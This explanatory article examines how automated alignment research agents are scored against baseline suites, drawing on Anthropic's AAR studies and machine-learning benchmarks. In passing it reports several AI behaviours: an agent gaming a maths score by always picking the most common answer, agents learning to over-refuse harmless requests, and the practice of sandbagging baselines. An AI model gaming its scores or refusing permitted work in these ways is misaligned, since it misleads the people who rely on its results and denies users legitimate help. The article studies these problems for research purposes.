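# Mandatory baseline suites for rewarding automated alignment research

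## How an automated alignment researcher earns credit

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes methods for making AI models safer, runs experiments to test them, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Alignment here means that a model does what its developers and users intend, without deceiving them or helping someone do harm. An AAR earns credit, as a reward or a place in a ranking, based on how far its method beats a reference score. A mandatory baseline suite is a fixed list of simple, established methods that must all be run, and the best score among them becomes the reference. The AAR earns nothing until its method beats that score.

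Mandatory baselines matter because an automated researcher's credit is the difference between its method's score and a baseline's score. An elaborate training recipe can score far above an unmodified model but no higher than the same model with a two-sentence prompt.

### One turn of the loop

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a loop typical of the field. Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel on one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent first reads a shared survey of earlier methods, a leaderboard of the other agents' scores, and the results of a new web search. It ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice as a short paper before it has any results. A second model reads the code and blocks it if the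 method copies the behaviour of a stronger model or uses test data. The agent then trains the target model, a small open model with two to seven billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submits the trained weights.

The agent submits the weights to a separate evaluator, which holds the test data. The evaluator runs three to five safety benchmarks and returns a score for each and a combined score. It also disqualifies the method if the model has clearly got worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agent posts the result where the other agents can see it, then starts a new session, keeping only a memory file of what it has tried. This repeats for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising.

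The agent uses the score as feedback for its next proposal, and the researchers use it to rank proposals and pick a winner, but this loop does not retrain the agent. A developer could also use the score in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. A badly chosen reference score would then affect the agent's learned behaviour as well as its position on a leaderboard.

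### Tasks that come with a usable number

The loop needs a number that a machine can compute without human judgment, and much of alignment research has no such number. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria of success, so experts agree on whether an answer is right. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, reasonable experts may disagree. Capabilities work is comparatively crisp because researchers can train a model, run a benchmark and adjust. The true signal for alignment would be whether a deployed model does something harmful, but researchers cannot safely deploy a dangerous model to find out, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests, simulated attacks and measurements of a model's internals. OpenAI's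 *How we measure alignment* gives a related reason for using proxies, which is that no developer can test a model in every situation it might meet.

Some alignment problems do have clean proxies. Anthropic's first AAR study used a problem that *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) calls "outcome-gradable", in which a strong student model learns from a weak teacher's labels. Methods are scored by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong student that a method closes. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), concedes that the team picked a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

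Some scores do not measure outcomes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a language model graded plans for a first alignment experiment from 0 to 100, with 50 representing what a median alignment researcher might write. An agent can raise this grade as readily as a benchmark score, but the grade is a judgment of a plan, made without running the experiment. A reference score helps less here. Having the same judge grade a plan produced by plain prompting would correct for general leniency, but not for a bias toward confident prose if only one of the plans is written that way.

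*Can we safely automate alignment research* ranks alignment work by how hard it is to check. Tasks where the goal is to raise a number are the easiest, ordinary empirical science is harder, and conceptual work may well be the hardest, since having people think about it is a weak form of evaluation. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts the design of benchmarks and metrics as conceptual work, which lacks a verifiable signal of progress. Choosing a reference score is probably conceptual work too. A machine can compute the margin over the reference score, but deciding whether that score is fair takes judgement, and an agent that optimises the margin has no incentive to question a reference score that is easy to beat.

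### The plain methods

Most alignment methods either change what a model does or detect what it is doing. A baseline is a fair comparison only if it does the same job as the method being tested, so a detector can't be the baseline for a training method.

Prompting changes a model's behaviour through text alone. A developer adds an instruction, such as "admit when you are uncertain", to the system prompt, the text the model reads before the user's first message. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't change, so prompting costs almost nothing.

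Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of good answers, adjusting its weights to make such answers more probable. Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Its best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the usual step of training a separate model to predict people's preferences.

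AARs themselves rely on these methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the web version of a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, classifies 98% of the proposals against sycophancy as variants of one published recipe, which fine-tunes a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of the proposals against power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. When an agent refines a standard method, it is natural to ask what the standard method would have scored by itself.

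Steering changes a model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. During generation, steering replaces an activation vector h with h + αd, where d is a chosen direction and α is the strength of the change. If d corresponds to Portuguese, the output should shift towards Portuguese. One method can also support another. Anthropic reports that its agents used steering to produce cleaner training examples for fine-tuning against sycophancy.

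For detection, the simplest tool that looks inside a model is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations h. It multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the model is stating something it knows to be false. A black-box monitor is a model that judges another model from its text alone. It can work from a prompt without any labelled examples, so it is an obvious first thing to try.

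A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that approximates an activation vector h as a constant b plus a weighted sum of many directions, h ≈ b + Σ z_f d_f, with nearly all the strengths z_f at zero for any given piece of text. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one represents a single recognisable concept. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) has agents search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represents a given concept. A researcher can use z_f to detect the concept or steer the model along d_f, so an SAE feature may need to be compared with a linear probe in a detection study and with a prompt in a steering study.

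### What a score can be compared with

A comparator is any method or model that a new method is compared against, whether or not it is plain. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives agents the code of a published paper with the paper's own method removed. The removed method serves as a comparator and a soft upper bound, though it is hardly plain.

The starting point is the untouched model or code that the agent receives. Each task in *FML-bench* (2026), for instance, gives the agent one established codebase to improve. In the loop of Chen and colleagues, the starting point is the untrained target model, whose score they label "baseline" in their formula. The label is common but a little unfortunate, because an untouched model is not an attempt to solve the problem. Beating it shows that a method has some effect, but not whether an easy alternative would have done as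 well.

A baseline in the stricter sense is a plain, established method, run as well as it reasonably can be. Wen and colleagues used a highly optimized prompt as one, alongside four hand-tuned methods from earlier papers. If a researcher writes the baseline prompt in one try and the agent refines its own method for two days, the agent's margin partly reflects the extra time. Matched compute means giving both sides the same budget for training, search and inference. Baseline sandbagging means running the baseline below its potential, through neglect or on purpose, so the new method looks better.

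A random control is a comparison in which the claimed mechanism cannot be at work. When Tan and colleagues test whether steering along an SAE feature brings out a concept, they also steer along a random vector of the same length. Any push of that size disturbs the model, so an effect that the random vector also produces can't be credited to the chosen feature.

A trivial predictor uses only a surface pattern in the data. For one set of maths problems in the study that Anthropic describes, the most common answer to each was usually correct. An agent found that it could score well by always choosing that answer, and did so. If this rule had been one of the baselines from the start, the agent would have earned no credit for using it.

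A mandatory baseline suite is a list of comparison methods, and the highest score among them is the reference. A method that claims to make a model more honest through a new kind of fine-tuning would have to beat every baseline on its list, which might include a carefully written system prompt, ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers, and the new recipe with its labels randomly shuffled.

### Headroom closed

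To turn two scores into credit, researchers commonly ask what share of the possible improvement a method achieved:

headroom closed = (method score − comparator score) / (best possible score − comparator score)

A result of 1 means the method reached the best possible score, 0 means it matched the comparator, and a negative number means it did worse. Chen and colleagues apply the formula to each benchmark, with the untrained model as comparator and a perfect score of 1 as the ceiling. They combine the results with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n results), so a single benchmark with no gain brings the total to zero. PGR has the same form, with the weak teacher as comparator and the fully supervised student as ceiling. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks whose score also has this form, with the minimum baseline at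 0 and the best published result at 1.

On a hypothetical honesty test where a perfect model would score 1, a model scores 0.52 before the agent trains it and 0.75 afterward. Measured against the starting score, the agent's credit is (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.23 / 0.48, or about 0.48. The agent appears to have closed nearly half the gap to perfect honesty.

That credit of 0.48 depends on the comparator, which could instead have been a system prompt asking for honesty or a standard fine-tune on honest answers. With a ceiling of 1, credit equals 1 minus the method's shortfall divided by the comparator's shortfall, here 1 − 0.25/0.48. As the comparator's score rises, credit falls at an increasing rate. An extra 0.01 on that score lowers credit by about 0.011 near 0.52 and by about 0.04 just below 0.75. Errors in measuring the score have a correspondingly larger effect. The benchmarks that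 Chen and colleagues selected have around 200 test examples on average. On a pass-or-fail test of that size, chance alone typically moves a comparator's score near 0.75 by about 0.03, which would be enough to shift credit by roughly 0.1.

Evidence from outside alignment suggests that, on a large share of tasks, the choice of baseline can change whether a submission counts as a success. In *JANUS*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran a research agent on 30 general machine-learning tasks, each with several human-designed baselines. When the agent used DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the same submissions beat the weakest baseline on all 30 tasks, the median baseline on 23 and every baseline on 13.

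As of early December 2026, no published system appears to withhold credit until an agent's method has beaten a full baseline suite, so the case for the rule has to rest on studies of its parts. *JANUS* rewards each step for improving on the agent's own best score so far. It reports the share of tasks on which the agent beats every baseline but does not use that share in the reward. Its tasks come from *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reproduces at least three strong baselines for each task. *MLS-Bench* scores the worst baseline at 0 and the best at 0.5, so a method that beats only the worst still gets a positive score. The steering score of Tan and colleagues is closest in form to the rule, since it counts only the gain over the unmodified model or a random direction, whichever did better. Neither is a rival method, so an agent that finds a feature for Portuguese never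 has to beat a prompt that asks the model to answer in Portuguese.

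## What research agents have had to beat so far

The baselines that research agents have had to beat range from a program that does nothing to the best of several tuned methods. The baseline in a paper's headline result is not always the one used to score the agents. In both of Anthropic's AAR studies, agents got credit for any gain over a weak teacher or an untrained model. The write-ups also report harder comparisons, but these did not affect the agents' scores.

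### Tuned methods from earlier papers

Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak-to-strong supervision, by Wen and colleagues, contains the closest thing so far to a baseline suite. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The student had to judge which of two chat replies was better, or whether a maths solution or piece of code was correct. The agents were not given the true labels.

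Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat data. One trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. Unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out what the student already knows. Critic training uses reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The fifth baseline was an optimized prompt that Anthropic had used with its own pre-trained models, and it involved no training. The write-up doesn't mention retuning this prompt for Qwen, so it may have been a weaker baseline than "optimized" suggests.

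The best of the four tuned methods reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, given the baseline code, reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents' score still used the weak teacher's performance as its zero point, so a method with a PGR of 0.15 would have earned credit despite losing to the best tuned method. Moving the zero up to 0.23 hardly changes the winner's result, which becomes (0.97 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.23) = 0.96. The change matters more for lower-scoring methods. For example, the agents' method of softening the labels of examples that the student finds hard to learn drops from 0.62 to 0.51.

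A method that beats tuned baselines by this much on one dataset may not be better in general. The agents could also submit to the test server as often as they liked, so the test data influenced their search. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' methods on a maths dataset and a code dataset, which they had kept out of the main search because agents found shortcuts in them. They allowed retuning of settings but no changes to the methods.

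According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the best method carried over to both maths and code, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 and 0.47 respectively. The other method worked on maths but failed on code. It relies heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which are much worse for code.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small-scale study, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the labels accordingly. On the production model it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they extracted the base model's preferences poorly, since they only asked it for a one-token choice between A and B. This single attempt with a method that wasn't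 the top scorer is weak evidence against the approach, but the large margin over tuned baselines remains unconfirmed at production scale.

### The untrained model as zero

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues covered ten alignment failures and measured credit against the untrained model. The failures included jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

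A separate experiment shows why the agents' score combined several benchmarks. When agents optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, their winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on it but −11.9% and 2.0% on the suite's other two prompt-injection benchmarks. That method would have scored zero under the geometric mean.

For each failure, the table gives the share of headroom closed by the best agent method and by the best of the human researchers' ideas that passed the study's capability check. The numbers come from the charts in Chen and colleagues' paper.

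| Alignment failure | Best agent method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | 82% | 51% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | no ideas submitted |
| Power seeking | 41% | 0% |
| Hallucination | 40% | no ideas submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | no ideas submitted |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% |

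For each failure, the researchers chose the target model with the most room to improve among those that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark for that failure. This makes sense for a study of mitigation, because a model that rarely deceives is a poor test of a method for reducing deception. However, a simple method might also improve such a model a lot, and a score measured from the untrained model doesn't show whether it would.

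The gains extended beyond the benchmarks that the agents optimized. For each of the ten failures, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten. The withheld benchmark for prompt injection tested a model using tools, a different format from the benchmarks in the agents' score. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

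The researchers then ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios and converses with the target for several turns. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles. The agents' methods made the target safer on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length. Petri is a cleaner test than the held-out benchmark, which the researchers had used to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

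The audits also show that a method can beat an untrained model on the benchmarks and still do worse than it in an audit. For deception and prompt injection, the researchers ranked the methods that had a positive score and had passed the capability check, then audited four from different points in each ranking. On deception, a method near the bottom of the ranking had a Petri score of 8.1, significantly worse than the untrained model's 7.5.

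A method from the middle of the deception ranking scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the error. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Four methods per failure are too few to establish that returns flatten above the middle. But if the comparator had been a middling method, the winning deception method would have shown no gain in the audit.

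### The capability gate

The evaluator's capability gate guards against methods that make a model safer by making it less useful. It uses 300 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The gate rejects a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three lies entirely below the untrained model's.

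All ten winning methods passed the capability gate, although instruction-following fell in every case. It fell by 9.5 to 12 points for the methods that won on prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The winning method for reward hacking also lost 10 points on maths. With samples of this size, a method fails only when it loses roughly 11 to 13 points. According to the paper, the gate rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

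Instruction-following fell in all ten runs, which is stronger evidence than any single drop. If training had no effect on it, this would happen about once in a thousand times, assuming independent runs. The runs aren't fully independent, because several share a target model and therefore a baseline measurement, but it still seems likely that training reduces instruction-following. A required baseline would make this loss easier to judge. If ordinary fine-tuning gave the same safety gain and lost three points instead of ten, few developers would choose the agent's method.

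When Chen and colleagues moved to larger models, they had twelve agents spend a week fine-tuning GLM-4-32B against a Petri audit of ten kinds of harm, and they added a gate against refusing harmless requests. The best submission that passed every gate scored 21.6 out of 100. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but failed the refusal gate. Without that gate, the agents would have earned more than twice the credit for a model that had partly learned to refuse. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the run's 73 rejections, and a second run, on Qwen2.5-72B, had the same problem.

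### Twenty-eight researchers, one attempt each

The August study also compared its agents with people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training objective, data sources and a way to generate the data. The team implemented the ideas, trained the target model three times with different random seeds, and scored the results with the same evaluator.

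The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. That average includes three failures where no human idea both passed the gate and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The human researchers in this comparison never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Selecting the best also biases the agents' result upward, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They read it as support for a division of labour in which agents generate promising methods at scale and people refine them.

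On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agent's version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. Because the core mechanism is the same, much of the gap between 51% and 82% could come from refinement, which the rules did not allow on the human side.

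The agents' margin also depends on which human idea they are compared with. The study's opening chart compares the average human idea on deception with the average of the agents' best methods. The French technology site Clubic, in *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*, gives the deception result as 85% for Claude and 20% for people, apparently from that chart. The best human idea that passed the gate closed 51%, and another closed 68% but failed it. If agents had to beat the best comparator, the human figure would be 51%, and the margin would shrink from 65 points to about 31.

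In another 30 runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas, which their instructions described as "the starting point and the thing to beat". This was the closest the study came to using a rival method as the baseline, but the scoring formula did not change, so agents still earned credit for any improvement over the untrained model. These agents scored about the same as those that chose their own direction.

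### Whether a prompt or a standard fine-tune was ever a comparator

The August study does not report a score for a system prompt in its main text or appendices. No agent could easily have submitted one, because submissions consisted of trained weights. Some of the methods do use prompts. For example, the best human idea on deception generates its training answers under a short instruction to be honest, then removes the instruction before training.

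The same proposal cites earlier results that suggest what a prompt might have achieved. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, a system prompt asking for honesty raised scores by 8.8 to 12.2 points. All the benchmarks in the agents' deception score also came from MASK. The earlier results may not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, the small model in this experiment, and the agents' winning method may well have beaten such a prompt comfortably. Testing the prompt would have required no training.

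The study also lacks a fixed, standard fine-tune as a comparator. The closest is an appendix experiment on sycophancy, in which Chen and colleagues tried to find out which part of a method produces the gains by repeating the agents' search with some methods forbidden. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning reached at most 4.5% of the headroom with data they made themselves and 6.0% with unaltered public data, while unrestricted agents reached 26.4%.

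Most of that difference came from self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher built from a copy of itself. Adding self-distillation alone to supervised fine-tuning raised the best result to 18.7%. Steering the teacher away from sycophantic answers seems to account for most of the rest.

These figures suggest that the unrestricted sycophancy method would have beaten ordinary fine-tuning. If a method closes a share c of the headroom above the untrained model, and a baseline closes a share b, then the method closes (c − b) / (1 − b) of the headroom above the baseline. On a benchmark that tests whether a model's feedback bends to the user's opinion, fine-tuning on public data closed 41.0% and the unrestricted method closed 67.7%, which is 45% when measured from the fine-tuning baseline. On ELEPHANT, another sycophancy benchmark, fine-tuning closed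 only 1.5%, so the unrestricted method's score falls only slightly, from 33.3% to about 32%.

So including the missing comparator would have reduced the method's credit by a third on one benchmark and by almost nothing on another. The experiment covered only one of the ten failures and one target model, with a single run for each restriction. The researchers did not test the restricted methods on the held-out benchmark or in Petri. Ordinary fine-tuning could be a much stronger competitor on the other nine failures. Across all ten, 56% of the methods agents proposed used supervised fine-tuning as their main training method.

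Chen and colleagues compared against the untrained model, which is the right reference for their question of whether agents can reliably reduce known failures. It needs no tuning, so nobody can run it badly, and it gives ten different failures a common scale. A developer who wants a less deceptive model may not care whether the recipe is new. But this comparator is less suitable for judging the agents as researchers, or for rewarding them in training, because an agent could earn as much credit for rediscovering something a competent engineer would have tried right away as for finding a new method.

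### A production model as the reference

Chen and colleagues also tested an agent on a much larger model, with a far more demanding comparator. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through some initial supervised training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent had to reduce all ten failures at once, as measured by Petri, and could only create training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8 after full production training.

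The agent nearly matched this reference using only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. However, the agent optimized its data against the audit that produced the final score and kept its best attempt, while production training has to cover many behaviours that the audit doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues say the result does not directly apply to overall alignment.

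The winning data came from simple templates and public datasets, so an obvious simpler baseline here too would have been 2,400 examples of good behaviour drawn from public datasets without search. If that baseline closed 60% of the gap, the improvement would be due more to the checkpoint than to the agent, whereas if it closed 20%, most of the improvement would be due to the agent's search.

An agent can also reach the top score on its assigned metric and have nothing left to beat. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by Arcadia Impact's alignment team, describes a run in which this happened immediately. The agents spent the rest of the run designing their own metrics and improving their scores on those, and eventually produced a correct and useful result.

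### Untouched code and published baselines outside alignment

General machine-learning studies use a wider range of comparators. The weakest is the blank program in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), where agents built an algorithm to detect and segment passages in Quran recitation data. All twelve runs produced a working algorithm and beat the blank program by a factor of 3 to 25. This shows that the agents can build such an algorithm unaided, but not whether it is good by the standards of the field.

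The 18 tasks of *FML-bench* start from something more respectable, an established method. The score is

improvement = max(0, (agent's score − untouched code's score) / |best possible score − worst possible score|)

The denominator is the metric's full range rather than the remaining headroom, so an agent that starts from a strong baseline can't score highly even with a perfect result. Six agents, all running GPT-5.4, averaged between 0.13 and 0.19. A simple hill-climber that keeps a change only if it helps scored 0.192, while an elaborate tree search scored 0.193.

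Clamping scores at zero hides failures and also raises the average. A method with no real effect will score above the baseline about half the time, and the clamp keeps those gains while setting the losses to zero. If the measurement error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, such a method receives an average credit of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With a σ of 0.03, the average credit would be 0.012. Some of the real scores are no bigger than this. On one image-classification task, the six agents' average scores ranged from 0.005 to 0.014.

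A baseline can also be a well-established method without being a serious attempt at the task. In one fairness task, agents had to reduce the gap between two groups in how often a classifier gives a favourable prediction. The code they were given used ordinary logistic regression with no fairness constraint, and its gap was 0.173. Two of the six agents removed essentially all of the gap, and the other four removed most of it. But the code came from Fairlearn, a toolkit that already offers classifiers with fairness constraints, and the agents' score did not depend on beating any of those classifiers.

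ResearchGym, by Garikaparthi and colleagues, set a higher standard. It gave the agent the code from five prominent 2025 papers, with the papers' new methods removed and the rival methods left in. A run counted as an improvement only if the agent beat the strongest rival method on the main sub-task. An agent running GPT-5 did so in 1 of 15 runs, by 11.5%.

Even that success was mixed. The task was to explain a model's predictions on time series, and the main sub-task had two metrics. The agent beat the baseline by 31% on one (0.589 against 0.448) and lost to it by 8% on the other (0.525 against 0.573). The reported 11.5% is the average of these two percentage differences. If success had required beating the baseline on both metrics, the count of successes would have been 0 of 15.

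ResearchGym also reports a score that leaves out the baselines by dividing the agent's result by that of the removed method. On continual learning, where a model learns new classes without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run scored 0.94, while the strongest baseline in the starting code would have scored 0.99. Without that comparison, the agent would seem to have nearly matched a leading paper.

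Garikaparthi and colleagues then tested whether the agent only lacked good ideas. They gave it a brief description of the removed method's central idea, without code or settings. On continual learning and on splitting materials-science text into tokens, the agent built working versions that still fell short of the baselines. Its main weakness was carrying out experiments, which newer models do much better. The 1-in-15 figure is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026, as the much higher success rate in *JANUS* also suggests.

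Newer agents also do well on scales that start from a poor solution. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks. Each task supplied a correct but deliberately suboptimal starting program and an expert's reference solution, and an automatic checker scored the agent's work from 0 to 1 relative to the two. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739.

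Li and colleagues also had language models judge whether the solutions were new. Of the 252 best solutions, one for each model and task, only three qualified as novel. The strongest solutions mostly adapted or combined established techniques. A familiar technique may be exactly what a slow program needs, but the most informative comparison for such a solution would often be a well-run version of the same technique. The scoring scale has no such point between the poor starting program and the expert's solution.

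## Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning as required comparators

A developer can change a model's behaviour by prompting it or by fine-tuning it on examples of the desired behaviour. Both options are inexpensive and most developers already use them, so any new method for changing behaviour has to be compared with them. Both are also easy to do badly, and a weak baseline makes the new method look better than it is.

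### What a serious prompt involves

The best prompt for one model may not be the best for another. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried to get honest answers from two Qwen3 models, which often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have the knowledge. The researchers tuned each technique on 10 questions and tested only its best version on 90 others. The best system prompt for Qwen3-32B was a demand for complete honesty, while the best one for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking described the model as a neutral encyclopedia. Part of this difference may be chance, because the researchers chose the prompts using only 10 questions.

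A prompt can also include worked examples (few-shot prompting). Casademunt and colleagues gave each model 16 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, along with the model's own correct answers. This raised honesty more reliably than a system prompt did, but adding more examples made it less effective. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of Claude models, found that few-shot prompting with 128 examples was the best prompting technique when used alone. The right number of examples seems to depend on the model and the task.

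The format of the prompt matters too. A chat model normally receives text inside a template that marks who is speaking. Casademunt and colleagues removed the template and asked the model to continue a document in which an "unbiased" AI answers after a censored one has refused. This was among the most effective techniques they tested. They also had the model write the user's next message. That had worked in earlier audits, but it made the Qwen models less honest than no intervention. A researcher who tried only this second format would have concluded that prompting doesn't work.

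How well prompting performs also depends on how many attempts it gets. One model that Wang and colleagues tested had a hidden goal that it denied when asked. When they sampled four prompted answers per question and counted a success if any was honest, prompting did about as well as their best intervention with one answer. Extra attempts only help someone who can tell which answer is honest, but if the new method gets several attempts, prompting should too.

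*From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that prompting is sensitive to phrasing and to the order of examples. A single phrasing is therefore a noisy measure of what prompting can do. The obvious remedy is to try several phrasings on development questions and score the best one on held-out questions.

### What a serious fine-tune involves

Supervised fine-tuning can update every weight in a model, but many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is cheaper. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

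W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here B has only r columns and A has only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the two probabilities. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

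The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the terms for the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster. A human proposal in the August AAR study by Chen and colleagues avoids DPO for this reason. It cites an earlier experiment with a small set of preference pairs, in which the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. A badly run DPO baseline can be worse than no training, and is then very easy to beat.

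Fine-tuning settings vary a lot between recipes. A sample DPO recipe in the same study uses LoRA with r = 16, a learning rate of 0.00001 and one pass over the data. The human proposal uses supervised fine-tuning with the same r, but a learning rate ten times higher and about two passes. According to the proposal, these are starting values to tune, and the choice of checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) is likely to matter more than any of them. A serious fine-tune would therefore search over learning rates and checkpoints.

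The source of the training answers can determine whether fine-tuning makes a model more or less honest. Casademunt and colleagues found that training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, made their censored models more truthful. When they kept the Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones from a DeepSeek model, honesty fell. A baseline suite that includes ordinary fine-tuning should therefore specify the data.

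### AxBench

The best-known case of simple methods beating elaborate ones is in steering. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen ways of making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. It tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on concepts taken from lists of SAE features, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model.

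For every concept, the model answered 10 everyday instructions. A language-model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A zero on any part makes the whole score zero. An answer that fully expresses the concept but gets 1 for instruction-following and 1 for fluency scores 1.2, while one that gets 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the others scores 1.5. This scoring penalizes steering methods that push the concept into the text at the expense of instruction-following and fluency. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made models worse at following instructions.

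For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept. The fine-tuning baselines were full supervised fine-tuning, LoRA, and LoReFT, which learns a small edit to the model's activations without changing its weights. The steering methods included the difference between average activations with and without the concept, SAE features, and the researchers' own ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction to both detect and steer. For each concept, the researchers used half of the instructions to pick the best of 14 strengths for each steering method, and scored the method on the other half.

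The table gives scores out of 2, averaged over the two layers for each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 0.68 (20 concepts per layer) | not run |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894 and SAE features scored 0.165. ReFT-r1 scored more than three times as high as SAE features, so a study that compared SAEs only with other steering methods might have presented it as a large advance. But ReFT-r1 scored lower than prompting on the small model and less than half as high as prompting on the large one.

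Prompting's lead over fine-tuning comes entirely from the larger model. Prompting ties with LoReFT on Gemma-2-2B and leads by 0.30 on Gemma-2-9B. A larger model probably follows instructions better, which would make prompting a harder comparator to beat as models improve, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

The fine-tunes could also have been stronger, since each learned from only 72 positive examples of its concept. Wu and colleagues kept the training set small so that the methods would be cheap and practical, but their synthetic examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so a thousand would have cost less than six cents. It remains open whether prompting, which beat these fine-tunes, would also beat ones trained on more data.

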